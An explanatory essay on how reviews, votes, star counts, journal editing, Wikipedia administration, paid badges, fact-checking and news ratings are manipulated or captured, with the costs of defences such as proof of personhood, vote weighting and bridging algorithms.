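The FTC brought its first case over paid fake reviews in 2019, against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought them on Amazon. A rule on fake reviews followed in October 2024. According to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it bans six practices, including creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment, and using groundless legal threats to suppress criticism.

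The rule covers AI-generated fakes, but what matters is whether the experience was real, so the law doesn't depend on AI detectors.

Fines can reach $53,088 per violation. If a fake review brings a seller $10 in profit, a one-in-5,300 chance of paying the maximum fine for it would cancel that profit. A small seller in Shenzhen may expect even lower odds, because American regulators have difficulty collecting fines abroad. The FTC has continued to bring cases that involve reviews. In October 2026 a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation after the FTC accused it of defrauding people who sought help against sextortion, partly by using deceptive reviews. The alleged harm went far beyond the reviews, so the case is weak evidence of how often the FTC will pursue a seller whose only offence is buying reviews.

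Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

The CMA has so far used these powers mainly against misleading prices. It had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025, according to *Direct consumer enforcement*, a progress report by its head of consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026). Five investigations into reviews were still open in mid-October 2026. They concern the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo, the funeral provider Dignity, the delivery service Just Eat and the food company Pasta Evangelists. The CMA has not found that any of these companies broke the law. Cochrane also warns businesses that asking their own staff to write reviews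 can be illegal, even without payment.

The CMA achieved more through investigations under the older law. In 2025 Google and Amazon gave it formal undertakings to do more against fake reviews in Britain. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of businesses that use fake reviews, and Amazon agreed to penalise the sellers and reviewers involved, who could be banned. Such penalties were largely missing when He and colleagues studied Amazon. They could also affect foreign sellers whom regulators can't easily fine, because a seller in Shenzhen still needs its Amazon account.

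## How votes and reputation scores are manipulated

Many websites curate by counting votes, because a vote takes one click while a review takes a few minutes to write. Reddit ranks posts by members' votes, eBay shows how buyers rated each seller, and programmers judge free software partly by its stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The combined result can be reliable even when individual judgments are poor, as long as there are many of them. If 200 users vote on whether an answer is correct, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time.

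This works only if each account stands for a separate person. If someone adds 50 accounts that all vote for the wrong answer, the expected result changes from 120–80 for the right answer to 130–120 for the wrong one. The majority is then right only about 21% of the time. The attacker has a fifth of the votes but usually decides the outcome, because the honest voters are split while the controlled accounts all vote the same way. In a yes-or-no vote among the same 200 people, someone with 50 extra accounts can pass any proposal that at least 76 of the 200 support. Many items online get far fewer than 200 votes, so a handful of accounts may be enough.

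### Why sites struggle to count people

In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many accounts that a system counts as separate people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed such attacks on networks of strangers' computers, but its argument also applies to voting sites.

A site could give every newcomer a test that takes real resources, such as a computing puzzle. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 people. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also pass it with any number of accounts, one after another. A site could instead let members vouch for newcomers, but this fails once the attacker has enough member accounts to vouch for more.

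Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, a large system can't reliably stop one participant from posing as many. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign them, and a change in how addresses work can remove the protection.

When new accounts are free, a cheat can abandon a bad reputation and return as a newcomer, even if everyone uses only one account at a time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a repeated game in which randomly paired members choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

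If members can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can easily take a new name escapes punishment, so the community has to treat newcomers worse than established members. In the model, veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and members behave well to avoid having to start again as newcomers. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little in a large community, because somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round.

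Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better than distrusting newcomers. The community loses about 5% of the gains from full cooperation if a tenth of its members are replaced each round, and 11% if a fifth are. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss. On eBay, for instance, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a veteran immediately.

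Distrusting newcomers deters cheats only if a good reputation is hard to earn. An AI agent that can post harmlessly for months at little expense could earn one on many accounts at once. Communities might then have to distrust newcomers for longer, which would hurt honest people more than the agents.

### Bought stars and automated voters

GitHub users star projects to bookmark or praise them, but programmers also use star counts to choose software, and investors use them to judge start-ups. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same projects,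 each project within a 30-day period.

They found 6 million suspected fake stars, less than 2% of the total. About 3.8 million of these went to 18,617 projects that seemed to have run a campaign, about 200 stars each. Even a small share of fake stars can affect many projects, because most projects get few real ones. At the peak in July 2024, one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run a campaign. One program that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake.

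The search flagged 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. Outsiders can't check how many projects it flagged wrongly, but 90% of those it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Bought stars attracted extra attention for less than two months and then became a liability. This might discourage a start-up that wants lasting users, but it won't discourage a malware distributor. About 84% of the projects in the campaigns were active for fewer than ten days, and many of them posed as pirated software or game cheats.

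A GitHub star contains no text, so a detector of AI writing can't identify fake ones. A simple script can add stars without AI, but AI could make the fake accounts harder to find. The suspicious accounts in the GitHub study rarely commented, reported bugs or contributed code. He and colleagues describe these activities as much harder to fake than a star, but AI agents can now do all three.

Digg, which began ranking news by readers' votes in 2004, encountered such agents when it relaunched in January 2026. It once had 40 million monthly users, according to Fortune's *Fresh off his bid to acquire TikTok* (2025). PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026) reports that in March it cut most of its staff and shut the site down, promising to rebuild.

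Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* says that spammers immediately noticed that links from Digg still carried weight with Google, and that sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that without trustworthy votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on", according to The Star's *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). Mezzell also admitted that Digg had failed to win users from established rivals. Bots were probably a bigger problem for the new site than for an old one, because it had few real votes to outnumber the fake ones.

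### How kind raters inflate scores

Scores can lose their meaning even when every account belongs to a real customer. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%, so by the end a perfect rating distinguished a job from only 15% of the others.

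To check whether scores had risen because freelancers had improved, the researchers trained a model only on early data to predict scores from employers' written comments, then applied it to later comments. The comments had become more favourable, but by much less than the scores. More than half of the rise over six years was inflation. For example, employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

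For ten months the site also collected private ratings, which it kept within the company. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28% still gave at least four stars in public. The site then began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that hid who had given which score. The private ratings started rising at once, although the written comments barely changed. Freelancers couldn't identify and punish a harsh rater, so the best explanation is that employers didn't want to damage someone's chances of finding work.

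This kindness reinforces itself. Four stars is mild praise when the average is 3.7, but it can lose a freelancer the next job when the average is 4.85, so an employer who means no harm gives five. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver's notice telling passengers that four stars meant "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where raters have no personal contact with those they rate, as with products on Amazon. They see a basic tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them honest.

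### How eBay stopped sellers retaliating

Raters also hold back when they fear retaliation. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could give each other positive, neutral or negative ratings, and whoever went second could see the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a neutral or negative rating, the seller went second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

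Traders could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw that rating if the buyer did the same. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that in laboratory markets this option distorted reputations and reduced trust, although it was meant to settle disputes.

In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers. From May, sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) measured the effect using a separate set of anonymous star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and left unchanged. Sellers' average score rose by 0.058 stars from 4.71. Scores varied so little between sellers that this was almost a third of a standard deviation.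 Rating inflation is unlikely to explain the rise, because scores had hardly been rising before the change.

Scores rose by 0.09 stars for sellers who had been below the median and by 0.03 for the rest. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since sellers with an unlucky run of ratings tend to recover anyway. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving eBay and concluded that careless sellers mostly began to behave better.

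Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) instead attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share. The two findings are partly compatible, because a bad seller who stays but sells less counts towards the second result but not as an exit in the first. Both studies found that buyers got better service. Sellers lost a way to warn one another about bad buyers, but this matters less because buyers usually pay before the seller ships.

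The labour market in the inflation study already guarded against retaliation in a different way, by revealing both sides' ratings at the same time so that neither could respond to the other. Scores still rose, so protecting raters from revenge doesn't stop inflation when they give high scores out of kindness.

### Picking the best score at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, began in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. The scale is similar to that of chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

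*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

To see how much this could help, they submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was luck. The more attempts a developer makes, the higher its best score is likely to be by chance. With margins this size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

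Real versions differ, so picking the one with the highest score also tends to pick one that voters prefer. But the developer hides the lower scores, as a bond issuer does when shopping for ratings, so the public can't take them into account.

Developers can also learn what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but readers don't have to trust their motives to accept their test with identical models.

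The operators replied in Arena's *Our Response* that all developers may test several versions and that they would state this explicitly. They argued that fresh votes quickly remove the bias. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. According to The Decoder, they disputed that submitting more versions automatically gives an advantage.

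New votes reduce the error due to luck. If a model's first 2,000 votes put it 20 points too high, another 2,000 would halve the error. But new votes don't remove the advantage of having chosen the version that best suits Arena's voters. A developer could also test ten versions without triggering the provisional label, and the best of ten identical models would still score about 16 points too high. Singh and colleagues would publish every score and limit developers to about three versions at a time, which would cut the error to about 9 points. The programmer Simon Willison says the hidden scores would also help outsiders judge how well developers are doing.

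### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to accept ratings only from customers. eBay at first let any user rate any other, but since February 2000 it has required each rating to relate to a particular transaction. This makes fake votes more expensive, though sellers can refund the purchases, as they do on Amazon. It doesn't prevent retaliation or inflation, since the raters in both studies were real customers. It also reduces the number of ratings, and it doesn't work for forum posts or free software because there is no purchase to check.

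Proof of personhood instead limits each person to one account. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version in which an intermediary gives everyone a single permanent pseudonym for each community. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a pseudonym inside that the intermediary never sees. Encryption can do the same electronically. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without revealing anyone's real name.

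Somebody must still check that nobody applies twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person process, which is expensive at scale. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested "pseudonym parties", where each person would collect one pseudonym in person. If every party were held at the same hour, nobody could attend two, which would satisfy Douceur's condition that everyone take the test simultaneously. But people who can't travel would lose their vote.

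Proof of personhood limits how many votes each person has, but not who decides how to use them. People can sell their verified accounts or hand them to AI agents. An attacker who wanted 50 votes would have to recruit 50 people, which would be hard for a malware distributor but perhaps not for a large company.

A site can also give more weight to accounts with a good record. If voters are independent and a voter is right with probability *p*, the best weight in theory is

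log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When votes are weighted according to each voter's accuracy, someone who is right 90% of the time can count for more than five people who are right 60% of the time, and an account that does no better than guessing counts for nothing. If new accounts also start with zero weight, 50 of them can't change the result. Data from GitHub gives some indirect support for looking beyond raw counts. Of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending list, although the archive covers just five programming languages.

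Weighting votes by accuracy requires knowing which past votes were right. This is possible for votes on weather forecasts but much harder for votes on essays. If the site treats the majority's view as correct, an attacker who controls the majority also controls who seems accurate. An attacker can also vote honestly on a thousand easy questions and then cheat on an important one, and AI lets them do this with little effort. Honest newcomers, meanwhile, have no influence until they build a record.

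Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X's published method models a rating roughly as

rating = *m* + *u* + *h* + *v* × *s*

where *m* is the overall average, *u* is how generous the rater tends to be, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The remaining term, *h*, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else, and a note needs a high *h* to appear publicly. If only one side likes a note, the method mostly attributes its ratings to *v* × *s*, and *h* stays low.

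With this method, a correct note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it, and a false post can spread while a note waits for enough ratings. The method is also less useful where voters don't divide into camps, as with most software on GitHub.

Requiring a majority in each of two opposed groups protects better against a one-sided crowd than against fake accounts. Suppose the 200 real voters are split into two such groups of 100. Fifty fake accounts in one group can't get a note approved if the other group rejects it. But if the attacker puts 25 in each group, the note needs only 38 real supporters in each, or 76 in all, the same number as in a simple majority vote. The attacker would first have to give the fake accounts convincing voting histories on both sides, which takes time but not necessarily much human effort.

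## Capture by insiders, owners, funders and governments

An attacker may need 50 fake accounts to swing a vote, but a journal editor can often approve a paper alone. Anyone who controls the people who make a curator's decisions, or the people they depend on, can capture the curator without changing its published rules. Reputation is a weak defence because a scandal would damage the curator's name, which the person making the decision often doesn't own.

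### Editors who help paper mills

A paper mill mass-produces poor or fabricated research papers and sells places on their author lists to people who want publications to advance their careers. According to *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*, editors reject most of these manuscripts. Some get through a careless review, and others go to author-suggested reviewers, who may be mill members using invented email addresses. A cooperative editor gives the mill a more reliable way to get its papers accepted.

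Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for such editors at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. Since 2006, 18,329 editors had accepted 276,956 articles, of which the journal had retracted 702. For each editor, the researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, given how many papers the editor had accepted each year. They flagged editors with far more retractions than expected, after correcting for the thousands of editors tested.

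A test flagged 22 *PLOS ONE* editors for accepting an unusual number of papers that were later retracted, and 33 for accepting an unusual number that later drew comments on PubPeer, a site where readers mostly report problems. Adding editors who had sent an unusual number of their own papers to flagged editors, and removing overlaps, brought the total to 45. They were 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. These figures imply that the journal retracted about 6% of the articles they handled and 0.2% of everyone else's.

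The method picks out editors with many retractions, which accounts for some of this concentration. A journal that catches one bad paper also probably checks the same editor's other papers more closely, and a mill could fool an honest editor repeatedly. But 25 of the 45 editors had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. Bad luck is a hard way to explain the record of one group of editors, based in four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, who sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

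Brokers sell access to journals more openly. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to track one company, ARDA, which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Some of these journals made little effort to appear selective, and one devoted to HIV care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, a database many universities use to decide which journals count, later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 journals it covered that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its journals. ARDA removed the dropped journals from its list and added new ones, so punishing a journal after the fact seems to move the trade elsewhere.

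The number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the whole scientific literature took 15 years to double. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the difference. They fitted these trends mostly to papers from before 2020, so the mills were growing quickly before ChatGPT was released.

AI now makes paper mills' articles cheaper to produce. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare articles but now also have AI write them, and AI can generate realistic datasets to go with them. The savings could let mills offer editors larger bribes. Suppose a mill sells the author places on a paper for $3,000, spends $1,000 on writing it and pays the journal a $1,500 publication fee. The mill can offer an editor up to $500. If AI cuts the writing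 cost to almost nothing, the mill can offer nearly $1,500. Competition might instead force mills to pass the savings on to customers, which would increase the number of papers for which mills need a cooperative editor.

AI may also remove some of the evidence. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared copied images, and found that clusters of them had appeared with the same publishers at about the same time, which suggests they were placed in batches. If a mill generates a new image for each paper, its papers can't be linked this way. The test for suspicious editors doesn't depend on images or wording, but it works only after someone has found enough bad papers. Journals are slow to act even on good evidence, and had retracted only 34% of the papers with copied images.

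### How Hindawi's special issues went wrong

Hindawi, a publisher of free-to-read journals, charged authors for each paper it published. It could publish more papers quickly through special issues, for which an outside researcher proposed a topic, edited the issue as a guest, invited papers and chose reviewers. Hindawi could add many guest editors without hiring anyone, but it knew much less about them than about its regular editors.

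The American publisher Wiley bought Hindawi for $298 million in 2021, when free-to-read publishing was growing quickly. Paper mills had by then infiltrated Hindawi's special issues, which Wiley suspended for about three months from October 2022. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023. Wiley expected the disruption to cut its revenue by $35 million to $40 million in the financial year ending in April 2024. It later closed many of the journals and stopped using the Hindawi name. Richardson and colleagues tested the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted or criticised papers and flagged 53 editors for accepting too many papers that were later retracted.

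Wiley seems to have lost more than the bad papers earned. Assuming each brought in $2,000, 8,000 papers would have earned $16 million, less than half of a single year's expected loss. The standard theory of reputation predicts that a publisher weighing its future profits against this gain would refuse the papers. But guest editors made the decisions, and a corrupt one could keep a bribe while Wiley bore nearly all of the loss. Most guest editors were unpaid and served for one issue, so they had little future income from Hindawi to protect.

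Delegation is risky even if almost all guest editors are honest. If one in 100 would take a bribe, a journal with 20 editors has an 18% chance of including at least one who would, and a journal with 500 has a 99% chance. Once a paper mill finds that editor, it can send them many papers. Growth targets make this worse, because an editor who accepts many papers quickly looks successful. Richardson and colleagues expected fast acceptance to be a warning sign, but found it less useful at *PLOS ONE*, which had once encouraged its editors to be quick.

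The problem probably extends well beyond Hindawi. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) flagged papers whose titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted paper mill papers. These made up around 10% of the cancer papers from each of Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, and 67% of those in one journal from Verduci Editore, a smaller publisher. Resemblance does not prove fraud, since honest researchers in a crowded field may also write formulaic abstracts.

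### A decade of control at the Croatian Wikipedia

Insiders can also take over a curator for political reasons. Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers, elected by other users, who can delete pages, lock articles and block people from editing. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an inquiry into the Croatian-language edition. The inquiry found that a small group of administrators had effectively controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and deliberately distorted articles to suit radical-right views. For example, the site played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

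Wikipedia's principles of neutrality and reliable sourcing still applied in theory, but the administrators decided who had broken the rules, and they used that power against people who disagreed with them. This can turn a minority into a majority without any change to the voting rules or any fake accounts. If 20 of a site's 60 active voters support the group in charge, the group can win the next election by 20 votes to 19 after blocking or driving away 21 of its 40 opponents.

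Croatian newspapers reported the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site, but the group kept control for about seven more years. The Foundation generally leaves decisions about articles to volunteers, and few editors of other Wikipedias could read the disputed pages. The inquiry also blamed the separate Croatian, Bosnian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian editions. Speakers of these languages largely understand one another, but dividing them among four editions made each community smaller and easier to dominate.

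A discussion open to editors from all of the Foundation's projects led, in November 2020, to a ban on the group's most prominent administrator across all of them. His closest allies also lost their powers, and other editors began to repair the articles. The inquiry was published several months later, so it explains how the group kept control more than how it was removed.

AI could help a group like this run extra accounts with convincing editing histories. It could also help the group's opponents, since anyone can now translate the articles and compare them with editions in other languages. Neither would have mattered much in the Croatian case, because people already knew about the distortions and the group's strength came from its power to block users.

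### Selling visibility and badges

A curator's owner can trade the curator's reputation for money. In November 2022 Twitter (now X) began selling the blue tick that it had previously given free to notable accounts whose identity it had checked. *Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention* (Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell, 2025) models a platform that can tell good content from bad and sells both views and badges. In the model, readers can't tell whether a post is good before they open it, but they know what share of the posts with a given badge are good, and they give those posts less attention when that share is low.

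A simplified version, in which the platform knows what each creator would pay and can easily find interested readers, shows why the platform might give good and bad posts the same badge. Suppose each view costs the platform 4 cents in lost advertising, and a spammer would pay $1 for a view from a fully attentive reader. If half of the posts with a badge are good, readers give them half as much attention, and all creators pay half as much for a view.

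If badges are accurate, a good creator who can't pay gets no views, because the platform would lose 4 cents on each view. But the platform could give this creator and a spammer the same badge and show each post once. The spammer would pay 50 cents, leaving the platform with 42 cents after 8 cents in costs. Readers would see some spam, but also a good post that the platform would otherwise have hidden.

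A creator's readers do worse if the creator can pay 50 cents for a fully attentive view. With an accurate badge, the platform would earn 46 cents after costs by showing the creator's post once. If the creator shares a badge with a spammer, the platform collects 25 cents from the creator and 50 cents from the spammer, or 67 cents after costs. The platform therefore prefers the shared badge, and readers give a good post only half their attention instead of all of it.

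Forcing the platform to use accurate badges would help the second creator's readers and harm the first's. Bar-Isaac and colleagues therefore conclude that no single answer fits the question of whether regulators should ban the sale of badges. In an earlier version of the paper, they showed that a ban helps consumers when bad content is cheap enough to show, relative to the cost of finding readers for good content, because the platform would otherwise mix in too much bad content.

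Creators who pay the most get a badge they don't have to share with spammers. In the example, they must offer at least 96 cents. If the platform could earn 50 cents from advertising on each view, an offer of 50 cents would be enough, because the platform would give up more advertising by showing spam. A fall in advertising prices can therefore lead a platform to sell less accurate badges. Bar-Isaac and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for Twitter's decision.

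The result that accuracy can harm consumers is easiest to accept for entertainment. Bar-Isaac and colleagues measure consumers' benefit by how much they engage with good content. In their basic model bad content only wastes time, though an extension considers more harmful content. Finding more good content would not compensate a reader who lost money to a fraudster with a blue tick. The researchers also assume that readers know how much bad content each badge covers, but many Twitter users presumably still took the tick as proof of identity. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered the paid tick deceptive.

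In the 1950s, record companies paid American radio disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. Listeners took airplay as a sign that the disc jockey thought a song was good or popular. After congressional hearings, a 1960 law made it a crime to accept such payments without disclosing them. A station could still sell airtime for a song if it told listeners.

Payola continued into the 2000s. In 2005 Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, who had found that the company gave radio stations and their employees gifts and trips in return for airplay. It had also hired people to pose as listeners and request its songs.

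The economist Ronald Coase defended payola in 1979 on grounds similar to those in the badge model. Airtime is scarce, and payment let small record companies compete with large, better-connected ones. The argument is stronger for stations than for disc jockeys, because a disc jockey who secretly takes money is also cheating the station. Either way, listeners who don't know about the payment will overestimate the song's popularity.

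Synthetic content increases a platform owner's temptation to sell misleading badges less than one might expect. Bar-Isaac and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of bad content and note that it can be produced automatically. In their model, the platform's gain from selling a misleading badge depends on what buyers will pay for attention, and making text easier to produce doesn't make a reader's attention worth more to a spammer.

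### Fact-checkers who depended on Meta

In December 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying independent organisations to fact-check posts. The organisations chose what to check and gave the verdicts, while Meta attached labels and showed posts rated false to fewer people. Meta became the largest source of income for many of them. Most of their readers paid nothing, so the organisations would have lost much less income by displeasing the public than by losing Meta's funding.

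In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written and rated by users, like those on X. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Many fact-checkers rejected the accusation and pointed out that Meta, not they, had decided what happened to the posts they checked.

A fact-checker can be biased and still be completely independent, so whether the fact-checkers were biased is a separate question from whether Meta had power over them. Counting verdicts against each party can't settle the question of bias, because an impartial fact-checker would criticise one side more if that side made more false claims. Meta's power is clearer. It exempted politicians' own posts from the programme, so it would not act on a fact-checker's verdict about a politician's claim, whatever that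 verdict was. A funder can protect people in this way without asking fact-checkers to change their verdicts.

Meta was entitled to stop buying a service, and its withdrawal doesn't show that it had influenced earlier verdicts. But any fact-checker that still relies on one large customer now knows how quickly it can lose that income. Synthetic content may increase this dependence, since it gives fact-checkers more to check without bringing them more paying readers.

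### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard rates news websites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether they repeatedly publish false information and whether they correct their errors. It sells the ratings to readers and to advertisers, who can't inspect every site themselves. An average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NewsGuard filed the complaint against the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

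In May 2025 the FTC demanded almost all of NewsGuard's records since its founding in 2018, including its customers' names. The following month it proposed conditions for a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, that would bar the merged company from directing advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, was among those who told the FTC that the conditions might not be enough. In September the FTC expanded its definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

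NewsGuard argues that this is punishment for its opinions, which the First Amendment protects. Before he became chairman, Ferguson had accused NewsGuard by name of leading boycotts of conservative media. NewsGuard also quotes an interview in which he said regulators can impose costs so high that the easiest course is to "Do what we say". It says its legal expenses have approached 30% of its revenue from advertising services, and that it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep ads off unsuitable sites.

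The FTC replies that it was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson notes that the investigation had 17 outstanding demands, many of them to organisations that don't rate news. He argues that the merger would have made boycotts easier to coordinate, and that the conditions cover any similar ratings service. He also says that legal costs are a normal part of investigations, that FTC staff had narrowed the demand, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published.

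The legal dispute doesn't depend on whether the ratings are biased, though both sides discuss it, because competing advertisers could use a fair list to organise an illegal boycott, and the Constitution can protect a biased rating. In 2025 a court dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, because it considered the ratings protected opinion. NewsGuard points out that it has faced accusations of bias in both directions and that Fox News scores higher than the left-leaning MSNBC. Neither point proves that its ratings are fair, since a rater can make mistakes about both sides.

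Consortium News and Newsmax were free to criticise the ratings NewsGuard gave them, and criticism can make a curator more accurate. The merger conditions instead stopped a major customer from using NewsGuard's ratings on its own initiative. A neutral rater would have lost the same business, because the wording covers any judgment about journalistic standards. The FTC's concern about collusion is legitimate in principle, but a narrower condition could have banned agreements between competitors and left each agency free to choose its own ratings service.

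There is no sign that NewsGuard has raised anyone's score in response to the pressure on it, so by that measure it has not been captured. The danger is greater for a curator that can't afford a lawsuit and could escape an investigation by giving a complaining publisher a better rating. Its audience would see only the new score and couldn't tell that the publisher's journalism hadn't improved.

In April 2026 three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar conditions in a settlement with the FTC. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that they may still consider publishers' viewpoints when a client tells them to. The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made the harm worse by extending the restrictions to more customers.

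A federal judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. That ruling did not settle whether the FTC had violated the Constitution. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in early October 2026 about the harm it had suffered.

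Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, had more success in court against a similar demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and the appeals court left the block in place that October in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission, et al* (2025). The FTC also withdrew this demand in April 2026.

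None of this pressure depends on AI. A language model might have reduced the cost of sorting through the more than 41,000 pages that NewsGuard gave the FTC, but it could not have replaced the customers that the FTC's conditions kept NewsGuard from serving.

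## Limiting entry by caps, fees and vouching

A curator with more submissions than it can inspect may try to reduce their number before reading any of them. It can limit how many items each person sends, charge for submissions, offer a smaller reward for accepted items, or require an existing member to vouch for newcomers. These methods select senders by how much they produce, how much money they have or whom they know, without examining the items themselves.

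### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv does not put papers through full peer review, but volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic scholarly standards. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. In the artificial intelligence category, submissions grew more than sixfold in two years, reports 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Moderators were seeing more thin papers, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense AI-written text.

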